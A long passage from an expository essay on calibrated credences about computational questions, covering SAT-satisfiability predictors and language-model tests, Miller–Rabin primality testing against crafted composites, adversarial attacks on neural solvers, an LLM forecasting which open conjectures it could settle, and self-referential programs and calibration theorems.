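The baseline is perfectly calibrated, and the answer it gives the higher probability is right 89% of the time. A constant credence of 0.43 would score 0.245. If a neural network scores 0.070 on the same formulas, it improves on the constant by 0.175, but the clause ratio alone accounts for 0.161 of that. Only the remaining 0.014, or 8% of the improvement, requires information about a formula beyond its clause ratio. If this network outputs 0.8 for a particular formula at ratio 4.0, that number may reflect little more than the class frequency.

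Tests of language models raise the same problem. Hazra and colleagues gave several models random 3-SAT formulas with at most 10 variables and 110 clauses. Away from the threshold, the models did well at finding a solution or reporting that there was none, but near it most models' accuracy fell to about 10%. Hazra and colleagues suggest that the models may associate long inputs with unsatisfiability, which is usually right when the ratio of clauses to variables is high. Among satisfiable formulas, most models did better when a larger share of the possible assignments were solutions. The exception was DeepSeek R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, which did about equally well however many solutions there were. The study measured accuracy, not calibration. Its models date from 2024 and early 2025, and much stronger ones have since appeared.

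Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, tested 12 language models, including GPT-5, on more than 2,700 3-SAT formulas. Some models scored well on the usual measures even though they called nearly every formula satisfiable. Zhang and colleagues therefore built pairs of almost identical formulas, one satisfiable and one not, and gave credit only when a model was right about both. A model that always answers "satisfiable" gets half of these formulas right but none of the pairs, and random guessing gets a quarter of the pairs right on average. By this measure, reasoning models did best, and GPT-5 did well on small formulas. Performance fell as formulas grew, and the models as a group did poorly above 25 variables.

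Zhang and colleagues also rewrote the formulas as questions about graphs and about packing boxes. Most models gave the same answer to both versions more than 80% of the time. This shows that a model applies a stable rule, but the rule can be wrong in both versions. Neither this agreement nor a unanimous vote over renamed copies of a formula can replace a test against known answers.

### Running times and arithmetic

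"This solver will finish on this formula within an hour" is a fixed sentence about a program, and here the class is also very informative about whether the sentence is true. In the 2012 experiments, the solver's median running time beyond 200 variables grew by a factor of about 2.3 for every 25 variables added, or roughly 600,000 from 200 to 600 variables. A baseline that uses only the number of variables will therefore look impressive on a collection of mixed sizes.

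Nudelman, Leyton-Brown and Hoos modelled the running times of three solvers on random 3-SAT formulas, once with varying ratios of clauses to variables and once with a fixed ratio. They report surprisingly accurate models in both cases. The fixed-ratio test is better evidence about individual formulas, because the models can't use differences in the ratio to predict running times.

Running time also depends on the answer, since a solver can stop at the first solution but has to exclude every assignment to prove there is none. Xu, Hoos and Leyton-Brown (2007), in *Hierarchical Hardness Models for SAT*, trained separate models of running time for satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas, then combined them using a predicted probability that a new formula is satisfiable. In their 2012 study, the solver tended to finish soonest on the formulas about which the decision trees were most confident.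 The predictor is therefore least informative about the slow formulas, for which a user would most like to avoid running the solver.

Uncertain credences can also guide a solver's search. Wu (2017), in *Improving SAT-solving with Machine Learning*, trained a model that correctly predicted satisfiability for 70% of random formulas with 300 variables. Wu then used the model's probabilities to choose whether a solver should first try "true" or "false" for each variable. The choice was correct for 78% of the variables that take the same value in every solution. The solver ran into 23% fewer dead ends, but the predictions took more time than they saved. Here the probabilities only need to be useful on average, because the solver makes many such choices and can reverse the bad ones.

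The answer to an arithmetic word problem is, in effect, the output of a short program. In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) measured how well five language models estimated the probability that their own answers to such problems were correct. They grouped the answers by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, a measure called the expected calibration error.

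One of the models, Llama-3.1-8B, correctly answered about 82% of the problems in GSM8K and 35% of those in GSMHard, which contains similar problems with larger numbers. With confidence measured as the average probability the model gives to the words and digits of its final answer, its calibration error was 0.17 on GSM8K and 0.62 on GSMHard. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 0.99 on GSM8K and 0.97 on GSMHard. An answer given with confidence 0.98 would then be correct about four times in five on GSM8K and about one time in three on GSMHard.

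Solved examples from the right source largely remove the error. Ma and colleagues used them to replace each confidence level with the share of answers near that level that were correct, which reduced both errors to about 0.06. As few as 50 examples helped substantially. But corrections often failed when they applied them elsewhere.

| Correction fitted on | Applied to | Change in calibration error |
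|---|---|---|
| Llama, GSM8K | Llama, GSMHard | −0.21 |
| Llama, GSMHard | Llama, GSM8K | +0.19 |
| Qwen, GSM8K | Llama, GSM8K | +0.46 |

Even the successful transfer had a calibration error of about 0.4. So calibration is a property of a predictor and a source of questions together, and it can be lost when either one changes.

A model can have a low calibration error without being able to tell its right answers from its wrong ones, as a constant forecast at the base rate does. Ma and colleagues do find a signal in individual answers. Averaged over the whole written solution, the probabilities tend to rise as the model works towards a correct answer and fall as it works towards a wrong one. Without correction, this average had a calibration error of 0.05 on GSM8K but 0.46 on GSMHard.

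### The limit on generating labelled instances

Training and testing a predictor takes many formulas with known answers, and solvers are too slow to label large ones. Each formula can instead be built so that its answer is known from the start. *It's Not What Machines Can Learn, It's What We Cannot Teach* (Yehuda, Gabel and Schuster, 2020) proves that this method can't cover all instances of a hard problem.

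Their theorem concerns any generator that tosses coins, runs in polynomial time, and outputs a formula with a label that is always correct. When the generator labels a formula "unsatisfiable", the record of its coin tosses is a short proof of that label, because anyone can rerun the generator with the same tosses and get the same result. If the generator could produce every unsatisfiable formula, they would all have short proofs, and the complexity classes NP and coNP would be equal. Most researchers believe that they differ. If so, every such generator misses some formulas, and classifying the ones it does produce is not NP-hard, so in this sense the predictor trains on an easier problem.

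The result does not depend on the kind of model or on how it learns, but it has limits.

- It assumes that NP and coNP differ, which nobody has proved.
- It does not cover slow solvers. Xu, Cameron, Selsam and their colleagues all used solvers for their labels, so what restricted them was the size of the formulas.
- It shows that some formulas are missing, but not that they make up a noticeable share of any particular distribution.
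- "Easier" does not have to mean easy. The hard-core problem built from one-way functions has an efficient generator of solved instances, and yet no efficient algorithm noticeably beats a credence of 1/2 on it.

At the other extreme, Yehuda and colleagues construct an NP-hard problem where the first bit of a long instance from any efficient generator reveals the answer with probability close to 1, even though the first bit is of no use on the problem as a whole.

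They also show the danger in an experiment on deciding whether the results of one database query always include those of another, an NP-complete problem. They labelled a small set of query pairs with a theorem prover and made 99 altered copies of each pair, using changes that keep the answer the same. After training on 15 million examples, their networks correctly classified 94.2% of new pairs made in the same way. Accuracy was lower on all 537 million pairs of a certain short length, where always answering "no" is right more than 90% of the time. It was lower still on freshly drawn pairs of longer queries with equal numbers of yes and no answers. They would have greatly overestimated the networks' accuracy if they had tested only on the altered copies.

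Generators of this kind are attractive because they are fast. In *Target-Aware Data Augmentation for SAT Prediction*, Gal, Ascher and Haber (2026) build satisfiable formulas around a secret assignment and unsatisfiable ones around a small contradiction. For 3-SAT, the contradiction is eight clauses on the same three variables, one for each pattern of negation, so every assignment violates one of them. With 200 variables, making one formula of each kind takes about 7 milliseconds, compared with 525 for the usual method of drawing formulas and running a solver.

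A program that looks for eight such clauses would classify all these formulas correctly. In a uniform random formula with 200 variables and 853 clauses, the expected number of such groups is less than 10^(−26). The program would therefore classify practically every uniform formula as satisfiable and be right half the time at the threshold. Selsam and colleagues saw a neural network learn this kind of shortcut when they trained the NeuroSAT design on formulas in which every unsatisfiable case contained a small contradiction. The network learned to detect the contradictions instead of searching for solutions.

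Gal and colleagues reduce the risk by matching the generated formulas to a target benchmark in features such as clause length and how often each variable appears. They propose using these formulas to supplement solver-labelled ones, and report that the combination improves predictions. The improvement has to be measured on formulas with independent labels, because a high score on the generator's own formulas could be due to the eight clauses.

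### A query with no known generator

Suppose a network gives a credence of 0.8 that a single 600-variable formula of unknown origin is satisfiable. If the network also supplies a solution, the user can check it in one pass through the clauses and be certain that the formula is satisfiable, wherever it came from. There is no comparable check for an answer of "unsatisfiable" or for a credence of 0.8 without a solution.

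The clause ratio is less helpful for designed formulas than for random ones. Eight clauses on three variables can form a contradiction, so a designed formula with 600 variables and only 100 clauses can be unsatisfiable. Counting how often each variable appears plain and negated can expose some planted formulas, but not those whose designer has removed the imbalance.

The user could gather more evidence by labelling similar formulas and testing the network on them. Labelling them requires a solver that can handle formulas of about the same size and difficulty, and that solver can probably settle the original query too. For much larger formulas, the user has no labels and has to assume that accuracy stays as steady as it was between 100 and 600 variables.

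The user can still bound a reasonable credence. Let w be the credence that the formula came from the source on which researchers tested the network, and let r be the satisfiable fraction of the formulas from that source to which the network gives about 0.8. The value of r has to come from the tests, and it equals 0.8 only if the network is calibrated. Formulas from other sources that get the same output could be satisfiable with any frequency from 0 to 1, so the credence that this formula is satisfiable lies between w × r and w × r + (1 − w).

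If r is 0.8 and w is 0.9, the range is 0.72 to 0.82, so the network's figure is still a useful guide. If w is 0.5, the range is 0.40 to 0.90. A bet at even odds that the formula is satisfiable is favourable regardless of the other sources only if w is greater than 0.625. The user can't get w from the network's test results, because it depends on what they know about where the formula came from.

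## Queries chosen by an adversary or picked by the predictor

The worst source of formulas is a person who knows how the predictor works and looks for queries it gets wrong. Calibration and the Brier score are averages, so wrong answers on queries with tiny total weight hardly affect them, but this person can make every query one of those.

Suppose a primality-testing program is wrong about one in 2^80 of the 2,048-bit odd numbers. Someone who draws these numbers at random will almost certainly never see an error. But there are 2^2046 of them, so the program is wrong about 2^1966, and an adversary needs to find only one. The wrongly patched estimator for the hard-core problem has the same weakness, because anyone can produce the questions it gets wrong by computing f on the string of zeros.

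The damage an adversary can do depends on how hard the errors are to find and whether the predictor makes random choices the adversary can't foresee. Primality testing is the best case for studying both, because mathematicians have calculated its error rates for random numbers and for numbers chosen by an adversary.

### A guarantee for each number

Most programs that need large primes use the Miller–Rabin test. To test an odd number n, it works as follows.

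1. Write n − 1 as 2^e × d, where d is odd.
2. Pick a random number *a* between 1 and n − 1, called the base.
3. Compute the remainder of *a*^d on division by n. If it is 1 or n − 1, the number passes.
4. Otherwise, square the remainder up to e − 1 times, reducing it modulo n each time. If n − 1 appears, the number passes. If it never does, n is composite.

A prime n always passes. By Fermat's little theorem, *a*^(n−1) leaves remainder 1 when divided by n, so repeated squaring must reach 1. Only 1 and n − 1 square to 1 modulo a prime, so either the first remainder is 1 or n − 1 comes just before the first 1.

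A composite number can pass the test for some bases, called false witnesses. Take 91 = 7 × 13, for which n − 1 = 2 × 45. With base 2, 2^45 leaves a remainder of 57 when divided by 91, so 91 is composite. With base 9, the remainder is 1, because 9³ = 729 = 8 × 91 + 1, and 91 wrongly passes. *Prime and Prejudice* (Albrecht, Massimo and colleagues, 2018) quotes a formula for the number of false witnesses, which gives 18 of the 90 bases for 91. For the number plate, 7614829, it gives 162 of more than 7.6 million, so a single random base shows that the plate is composite with a probability of about 99.998%.

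Louis Monier and Michael Rabin proved that any odd composite n passes the Miller–Rabin test for at most a quarter of the bases. The probability that n passes for t independent random bases is therefore at most (1/4)^t, which is 2^(−80) for 40 bases. This probability is only over the tester's random choices, with n fixed, so the bound holds no matter who chose n or why, as with the random multipliers that turn one question about squares into many.

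The bound limits how often a composite passes, but a credence that n is prime also requires a prior. Suppose n comes from someone so untrustworthy that the odds are 99 to 1 that it is composite. Each round n passes divides those odds by at least 4. After two rounds they are at most 6.2 to 1, so the credence that n is prime could be as low as 14%. After ten rounds it is at least 99.99%, and after 40 the odds that n is composite are below one in 10^22. This credence is about one fixed sentence and rests on a probability, but it doesn't require a distribution from which n was drawn.

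### Average error over random numbers

Many users draw their own numbers and want a prime quickly. They can draw random odd numbers of a given length and keep the first that passes t rounds. *Average case error estimates for the strong probable prime test* (Damgård, Landrock and Pomerance, 1993) bounds the probability that this number is composite.

| Binary digits | Rounds | Probability that the returned number is composite, at most | Probability that a given composite passes, at most |
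|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 2^(−44) | 2^(−20) |
| 300 | 5 | 2^(−60) | 2^(−10) |
| 600 | 1 | 2^(−75) | 2^(−2) |

One round is enough for a random 600-digit number because large composites with many false witnesses are extremely rare. For most composites, almost any base shows that the number is composite.

The last two columns give bounds on different probabilities, and the bound for a given composite doesn't imply the bound for a returned number. About one in 710 odd numbers with 2,048 binary digits is prime. If a quarter of the bases were false witnesses for every composite, the composites that passed two rounds would outnumber the primes by about 44 to 1. *Further investigations with the strong probable prime test* proves that the probability of returning a composite is nevertheless at most 4^(−t) for every length and every number of rounds t. *Average Case Error Estimates of the Strong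 Lucas Test* (2023) gives average bounds for the strong Lucas test, an alternative based on a different property of primes.

All these averages are frequencies over an instance distribution from which the user draws the number, so they no longer hold when somebody else supplies it.

### Composites built to pass

In some communication protocols, one party supplies a prime for the encryption. A supplier who sends a suitable composite instead may be able to read the messages later. The maintainers of socat, a data-transfer tool, once warned users that a 1,024-bit number built into the program was not prime, and they could not rule out a deliberate trapdoor.

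Albrecht and colleagues examined how widely used software libraries handled such numbers. By default, OpenSSL used the average-case estimates to choose the number of rounds, so it ran only two on numbers with 1,300 or more binary digits. Its documentation put the error rate below 2^(−80), which is right for random numbers. But if x is odd and 2x + 1 and 4x + 1 are both prime, their product has as many false witnesses as the theorem allows. (The number 91 is of this form, with x = 3.) Albrecht and colleagues built such a product with 2,048 binary digits, and OpenSSL accepted it as prime with probability 1/16. If a program silently rejects bad numbers and lets the sender try again, the sender has about a 96% chance of getting one accepted within 50 attempts.

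The GMP library's primality test ran as many rounds as the user asked for, but it started its random number generator from the same state every time, so the bases depended only on n, the number being tested. An adversary could therefore run the whole test in private and submit only a number that passed. Albrecht and colleagues constructed a 1,024-bit composite that always passed up to 15 rounds, the minimum GMP recommended.

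Four other libraries, including WolfSSL and Cryptlib, picked bases at random from a fixed list of primes. Arnault's method constructs a composite that passes the primality test for every prime on such a list, so neither the random choice of bases nor the number of rounds makes a difference.

| How the test gets its bases | What the adversary can do beforehand | Probability that a crafted composite passes |
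|---|---|---|
| 40 fresh random bases | build a composite with the most false witnesses | at most 2^(−80) |
| 2 fresh random bases | the same | 1/16 |
| 15 bases that depend only on n | run the test and keep a composite that passes | 1 |
| any number of random bases from a fixed list | build a composite that passes for the whole list | 1 |

Random bases protect the tester only if the adversary must submit the number before learning anything useful about them. Drawing the number at random would also protect the tester, but here the adversary chooses it.

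A test can also resist an adversary without hidden randomness. The Baillie–PSW test, which Albrecht and colleagues recommend, combines a Miller–Rabin round with base 2 and a Lucas test. An adversary can foresee every step, but nobody knows a composite that passes, and there is none below 2^64. Carl Pomerance has given a heuristic argument that infinitely many exist. The test therefore probably errs on some inputs, and its users rely on nobody being able to find one, just as users of a hash function rely on nobody finding a collision. Massimo and Paterson later designed a test whose guarantee covers all inputs, in *A Performant, Misuse-Resistant API for Primality Testing*.

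### Finding an algorithm's errors from its program

No one has an efficient test for satisfiability with a guarantee like Miller–Rabin's. If P ≠ NP, every efficient algorithm for the problem must fail on some formulas, but that alone doesn't mean an adversary can find them. *If NP Languages Are Hard on the Worst-Case* (Gutfreund, Shaltiel and Ta-Shma, 2007) proves that an adversary who has the algorithm's program can find some efficiently. For infinitely many formula lengths, the adversary's procedure outputs at most three formulas, and the algorithm is wrong about at least one of them.

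The idea is to ask the algorithm, B, about the statement "B is wrong about some formula of length n". If the statement is true and B rejects it, then B is wrong about the statement itself. If B accepts it, one can try to use B to find the formula it gets wrong. But the statement must first be written as a Boolean formula, which requires a quick way to check any proposed error. No quick check is known for the case where B calls an unsatisfiable formula satisfiable, because there may be no short proof that the formula is unsatisfiable.

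Gutfreund and colleagues avoid this difficulty by using B to build a search procedure, S, which reports "satisfiable" only when it has a solution.

1. S runs B on the formula. If B outputs "unsatisfiable", so does S.
2. Otherwise, S sets the first variable to true and then to false, and runs B on both of the resulting formulas. It continues with one that B calls satisfiable, and fixes the next variable in the same way.
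3. If B calls both unsatisfiable, S stops and outputs the two formulas together with the one they came from. A formula is satisfiable exactly when at least one of the two is, so B must be wrong about at least one of the three.
4. If S manages to fix every variable, it checks the assignment. If the assignment doesn't work, B has called a formula with no variables left, which is plainly false, satisfiable.

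The third step tests coherence, and it applies to credences too. If a predictor gives credences of 0.3 and 0.1 to the two shorter formulas, the laws of probability allow a credence of at most 0.4 for the original formula.

Let φ_n be the statement "there is a satisfiable formula of length n for which S finds no solution". S is efficient because B is, so anyone who has such a formula and a solution to it can check φ_n by running S. A standard translation therefore turns φ_n into a Boolean formula whose variables encode the missed formula, its solution and the steps of the computation. Suppose φ_n is true and we run S on this Boolean formula.

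| Result of running S on φ_n | Where B is wrong |
|---|---|
| inconsistent answers | on at least one of the formulas that S outputs |
| "unsatisfiable" | on φ_n, which is satisfiable |
| a solution | the solution contains a satisfiable formula x that S misses, so run S on x |

In the last case, S can't find a solution to x. Either S exposes inconsistent answers, or it outputs "unsatisfiable" because B did, in which case B is wrong about x. φ_n is about B's answers to other formulas, so its truth doesn't depend on B's answer to φ_n, unlike the output of a program that consults the predictor about its own result.

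A developer could add the correct answers for these formulas to B, but the result would be another efficient algorithm, and the adversary could run the procedure again to find formulas on which it fails. If B outputs credences, one can round them at 1/2 and apply the theorem. The rounded answer is wrong on at least one of the formulas, so B's squared error there is at least 0.25, the error that a credence of 1/2 would give.

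The theorem also yields an instance distribution tailored to the algorithm, obtained by sampling at random from the formulas that the procedure produces. For infinitely many lengths, a deterministic algorithm is wrong about a sampled formula with probability at least one in six. Vereshchagin's *An improving on Gutfreund, Shaltiel, and Ta-Shma's paper* raises the guaranteed error rate for randomised algorithms to just under one in three. These results are consistent with the evidence that satisfiability lacks a random self-reduction, because that evidence concerns reductions that have access only to a predictor's answers and use a distribution fixed before the predictor is known, whereas here the adversary reads the program first. Gutfreund and colleagues also describe a single distribution on which every efficient algorithm fails at a noticeable rate (assuming that efficient randomised algorithms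 can't solve NP problems either), but sampling from it takes slightly more than polynomial time.

The result is about what is possible in principle. It gives no way to tell in advance which lengths will work, and φ_n has to encode S's whole computation, including many runs of B. For a large neural network, the formula would be far too big to use as input. In practice, adversaries have used more direct methods.

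### Small changes to a formula

Geisler, Sommer and colleagues (2021), in *Generalization of Neural Combinatorial Solvers Through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*, attacked NeuroSAT, the network that searches for solutions. They used only changes that can't affect whether the formula is satisfiable, so there is no need to run a solver on the altered formula. In a satisfiable formula with a known solution, an attacker can add or remove literals as long as each clause keeps at least one literal that the solution makes true. In an unsatisfiable formula, an attacker can add new clauses, or remove literals from existing ones as long as no clause becomes empty.

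The attack uses the network's parameters to find the permitted changes that would increase the network's error most. For comparison, Geisler and colleagues made the same number of permitted changes at random.

| Variables per formula | Accuracy on unchanged formulas | After random changes | After chosen changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–40 | 89% | 86% | 50% |
| 50–100 | 81% | 79% | 39% |

Half the formulas are satisfiable, so after the attack the network does no better than chance on the smaller formulas and worse on the larger ones. The attack typically changed 5% of the literals, but changing 0.2%, or two in a formula with 1,000 literals, was enough to bring accuracy on satisfiable formulas below 50%. Random changes of that size had almost no effect, so a developer who tested the network on randomly altered formulas would have concluded that it was robust.

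Accuracy fell most on satisfiable formulas, to below 20% after moderate changes, so a failed search is much weaker evidence that a formula is unsatisfiable. If an adversary cuts the share of satisfiable formulas that the network solves from 70% to 20%, then 40 of every 90 failures are on satisfiable formulas, and the right credence that a formula is satisfiable after a failed search rises from about 0.23 to 0.44.

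Training on altered formulas raised accuracy under attack only slightly, from 50% to 54% on the smaller formulas. Geisler and colleagues also attacked neural solvers for route planning. *Adversarial Instance Generation and Robust Training for Neural Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) lists later attacks on such solvers, along with a defence that combines several networks.

Language models can also change their answer when only the presentation changes. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues, 2026) tested freely available reasoning models on formulas with two literals per clause, which a simple algorithm can decide quickly. Shuffling the clauses changed accuracy significantly for every family of formulas, and raised it for one. Rewriting each clause as a short passage of a detective, spy or heist story lowered accuracy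 by about 25 percentage points. A language model wrote and checked the stories, so a few clauses may have changed meaning, but over 95% passed the check at the first attempt. Nobody chose these rewrites to defeat a particular model, so an adversary who tried many versions on one model and kept the worst could lower its accuracy at least as much.

An adversary can defeat a forecast of how long a conventional solver will take, even though the solver doesn't give wrong answers. Fravel, Koutecký and Tsitsei (2026), in *Hard Instances on Demand*, used a general-purpose optimiser to search for slow formulas with 200 variables and at most 1,000 clauses. Its only information about the solvers was their measured times, and each run tried 100,000 formulas. The slowest formula it found took the fastest of three solvers 12 seconds. In a random search of the same size, the slowest formula took 0.47 seconds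 and a typical one about 0.01.

Someone who had timed 100,000 random formulas and seen every one finish within half a second might have a credence of 0.99999 that one of these solvers will finish the next formula within a second. This credence would be well calibrated for random formulas, but the solver does not finish the evolved formula within a second.

The slowness was partly specific to the targeted solvers, since a fourth solver needed only 0.63 seconds. Fravel and colleagues also evolved hard cases of the travelling salesperson problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities, for a solver that makes random choices. Some of the difficulty was again specific to the search, this time to its random seeds. One case took 9.97 seconds with the seven seeds used during the search but 1.31 seconds with new seeds. Another case depended less on the seeds, and its time fell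 only from 13.5 to 7.99 seconds.

### Problems that the predictor picks itself

A predictor can also end up with unfavourable queries when it chooses them itself. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a field that uses differential equations to study curved spaces. They told the model to include only conjectures it thought it had at least a 50% chance of proving or disproving in one or two focused sessions, and to state its probability of success for each. The model then spent about three weeks trying to settle them.

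Eight of the 100 turned out to have been solved before the forecasts, and five did not state a clear and faithful question. On the remaining 87, the model's average forecast was 0.617, or about 54 expected successes. It resolved nine (10.3%), with proofs checked in the formal language Lean. Some of these proofs assume known geometric facts.

| Forecast | Problems | Average forecast | Resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
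| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 0.525 | 2 |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 0.621 | 1 |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 0.724 | 3 |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 0.825 | 3 |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0.900 | 0 |

The Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 that would have resulted from forecasting 0.5 for every problem. Forecasting 0.103 for every problem would have scored 0.093, but nobody could have known in advance to use that number.

The model's forecasts seem to put the problems in a useful order. Khaitan and colleagues measured this with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Random ordering gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1. The model scored 0.714, but this figure is uncertain because there were only nine successes, several of them on closely related problems. When Khaitan and colleagues resampled a slightly larger set of 92 problems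 by groups of related problems, the 95% interval ran from 0.41 to 0.91, which includes 0.5. The model also may not have put equal effort into each problem, and extra effort on those with high forecasts could have improved the ordering.

The low success rate has at least two possible explanations. The model's forecasts may be too high for open problems in general. Or they may be too high for some problems and too low for others, in which case a list of problems with high forecasts will contain mostly those whose forecasts are too high. Suppose the field has 1,000 open problems, and the model lists the 100 to which it assigns a probability of 0.55.

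| | Noisy forecasts | General overconfidence |
|---|---|---|
| 100 listed problems: forecast | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 100 listed problems: share it can resolve | 10% | 10% |
| 900 unlisted problems: forecast | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| 900 unlisted problems: share it can resolve | 10% | 3% |
| All 1,000: average forecast | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| All 1,000: share it can resolve | 10% | 4% |

In the first column, the average forecast over the whole field is exactly right, but the listed problems still make the model look very overconfident. The evolved route-planning problem that took 9.97 seconds is similar. The optimiser kept it because its measured times were high, which was partly due to chance in the seven seeds.

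A forecaster who is calibrated at every level stays calibrated when problems are selected by their forecasts. If the model can solve 55% of all the problems with a forecast of 0.55, then it can solve 55% of a list of just those problems. The model's forecasts above 0.5 were therefore badly calibrated under either explanation. The explanations differ on forecasts below 0.5, and the study has none, as Khaitan and colleagues acknowledge. Telling the explanations apart would require drawing open problems at random, recording all the forecasts, and checking whether the low ones are too low or too high.

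These forecasts also give the probability that the model proves or disproves the conjecture in the time available, so a forecast of 0.1 is compatible with near certainty that the conjecture is true. Other people's work settled three of the 87 conjectures after the forecasts, and these still count as failures of the model. In another case, the model gave itself an 85% chance of showing that a certain surface has index four (the index is the number of independent ways to deform the surface that reduce its area). It reduced the claim to two conditions on the signs of certain quantities but could not prove them. This failure is evidence against the 85% forecast, but hardly any evidence against the claim. A credence in the conjecture itself would have to be stated separately, and it could not yet be scored for 75 of the 87 conjectures because they remain unsettled.

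### Adversaries in a market

A logical inductor faces adversaries by definition, since its traders can bet only on the sentences that look mispriced.

This gives some protection against traps like the one Gutfreund and colleagues set. Suppose the search procedure built from an efficient algorithm B misses some solution at every length. Then the formulas φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … are all satisfiable, and an efficient program can list them. By provability induction, the price of "φ_n is satisfiable" on day n tends to 1, even if B outputs "unsatisfiable" for every formula. Gutfreund and colleagues' theorem doesn't give a similar trap for the market itself, because the known way of computing its prices takes far longer than polynomial time.

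The unbiasedness theorems also give some protection against selection by score, because they cover any efficient way of picking decidable sentences, including picking those with high prices. A market could not keep pricing an endless selection of such sentences at about 0.6 while only a tenth of them were true.

But these guarantees hold only in the long run, with no general bound on how long that is. The adversary's list must also be efficiently computable. If finding each new sentence for the list takes a long search, the guarantee applies only to prices on correspondingly later days. A logical inductor may also misprice any finite number of sentences, so the guarantee doesn't protect against an adversary who needs only one error. The criterion therefore gives no assurance to someone who must decide today whether to trust that a single number from a stranger is prime. The Miller–Rabin test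 with forty fresh random bases limits the chance of accepting a composite to 2^(−80) on the first attempt.

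## Sentences and programs whose truth depends on the prediction

An adversary who wants a primality test to fail has to find a number on which it fails, and the test's output does not affect whether that number is prime. A program's behavior, however, can depend on a prediction about it. For example, the program can run the predictor on itself and then do the opposite of the prediction.

### A program that contradicts its predictor

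Let P be a deterministic program that takes the text of any other program and always returns a number between 0 and 1, its credence that the other program will output 1. Anyone who has P can write a program D that works as follows.

1. D obtains a copy of its own text.
2. D runs P on that text and gets a credence p.
3. If p is below 1/2, D outputs 1. Otherwise it outputs 0.

| P's credence that D outputs 1 | D's output | Squared error |
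|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.49 |
| 0.49 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |

The squared error is (1 − p)² when p is below 1/2 and p² otherwise, so it is never less than 1/4.

For the first step, D needs only a recipe for producing a copy of its own text. It could not contain the full copy, because it would then have to be infinitely long. An English example of such a recipe is the instruction: Write down the following words, then write them again in quotation marks: "Write down the following words, then write them again in quotation marks:". Anyone who obeys it writes out the whole instruction. Programmers call this trick quining, and by Kleene's second recursion theorem, every program can use it. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano point out in *Reflective Oracles* (2015) that it can even let two programs access each other's text.

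A reasoner with slightly more time than P can predict D by running it. If P takes a billion steps on D's text, D takes a billion steps plus the few it needs to copy the text and compare p with 1/2. P can't use this method, because a run of D includes a complete run of P. If P ran D, D would start P, which would start D again, and P would never return an answer.

A predictor allowed two billion steps can run D to the end and predict its result with certainty, but someone can write another program that runs the new predictor. Adding the correct answer for D to P fails in the same way. It also failed for the satisfiability algorithms that Gutfreund and colleagues study, since they can construct new inputs that those algorithms get wrong.

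This affects how the first position should treat the example. In the hard-core problem, no efficient algorithm does noticeably better than a credence of 1/2. Let P instead be a deterministic polynomial-time estimator, and let the instance distribution contain, for each size k, only the program D_k that contradicts P at that size. P has a mean squared error of at least 1/4, while a rival that runs D_k has an error of 0 and also runs in polynomial time. P is therefore not optimal for this distribution, and no deterministic efficient estimator is optimal for every distribution. Kosoy's definition avoids contradiction because it fixes the distribution before the estimator is chosen.

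### Ten rounds against an adversary

The same trick works against a forecaster who predicts a series of events and learns from each outcome. In 1982 the statistician Philip Dawid proved that a forecaster with coherent credences must be certain of being calibrated in the long run. He doubted that any coherent forecaster would be calibrated on every sequence of events, but he didn't rule it out. *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (Oakes, 1985) proved that none is. In Oakes's construction, the probability of rain on days with a forecast of a never equals a. For forecasts up to 1/2, that probability is a + 1/2, so it rains on about 80% of the days with a forecast of 0.3.

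Dawid's own construction is deterministic, with rain occurring exactly when the forecast probability of rain is below 1/2. The forecaster could use Laplace's rule, for example, which gives rain a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) after k rainy days out of n.

| Day | Rainy days so far | Forecast | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 0 | 0.50 | dry |
| 2 | 0 of 1 | 0.33 | rain |
| 3 | 1 of 2 | 0.50 | dry |
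| 4 | 1 of 3 | 0.40 | rain |
| 5 | 2 of 4 | 0.50 | dry |
| 6 | 2 of 5 | 0.43 | rain |
| 7 | 3 of 6 | 0.50 | dry |
| 8 | 3 of 7 | 0.44 | rain |
| 9 | 4 of 8 | 0.50 | dry |
| 10 | 4 of 9 | 0.45 | rain |

The average forecast of 0.46 is close to the actual frequency of rain, which was 0.5, but it never rained on the five days with a forecast of 0.5 and always rained on the other five. The Brier score is 0.30. A rule that took the alternation into account would not help, because if the rule forecast 0.1 for day 11, it would rain that day.

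No deterministic rule can do better in the long run. All days with the same forecast have the same weather, and the forecast differs from it by at least 1/2. So if we group the days by their exact forecasts, the average gap between forecast and frequency is always at least 1/2.

### Randomised forecasts

Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, proved that a forecaster can be calibrated in the long run by choosing forecasts partly at random. Nature may know the forecaster's method, but must choose the weather without knowing the result of the random choice.

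Dean Foster published a simple method of this kind in 1999 that randomises only between neighbouring forecasts. Suppose the forecaster uses the values 0, 0.01, 0.02, up to 1, and keeps a balance for each one, equal to the number of rainy days that followed that forecast minus the number it predicted. If the balance is +6 at 0.49, where it has rained more often than forecast, and −3 at 0.50, where it has rained less often, the forecaster announces 0.49 with probability 1/3 and 0.50 with probability 2/3.

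The aim is to keep the squares of the balances small. Let y be 1 if it rains and 0 if not. Apart from a small term that doesn't depend on the size of the balances, the expected change in half the sum of their squares is

6 × (1/3) × (y − 0.49) − 3 × (2/3) × (y − 0.50) = 0.02.

The weather cancels out, so the value of y can't hurt the forecaster. The balance at 0 can't be negative and the balance at 1 can't be positive. So either some value has a balance of exactly 0, and the forecaster announces that value, or the balance changes sign between two neighbours, which form a suitable pair.

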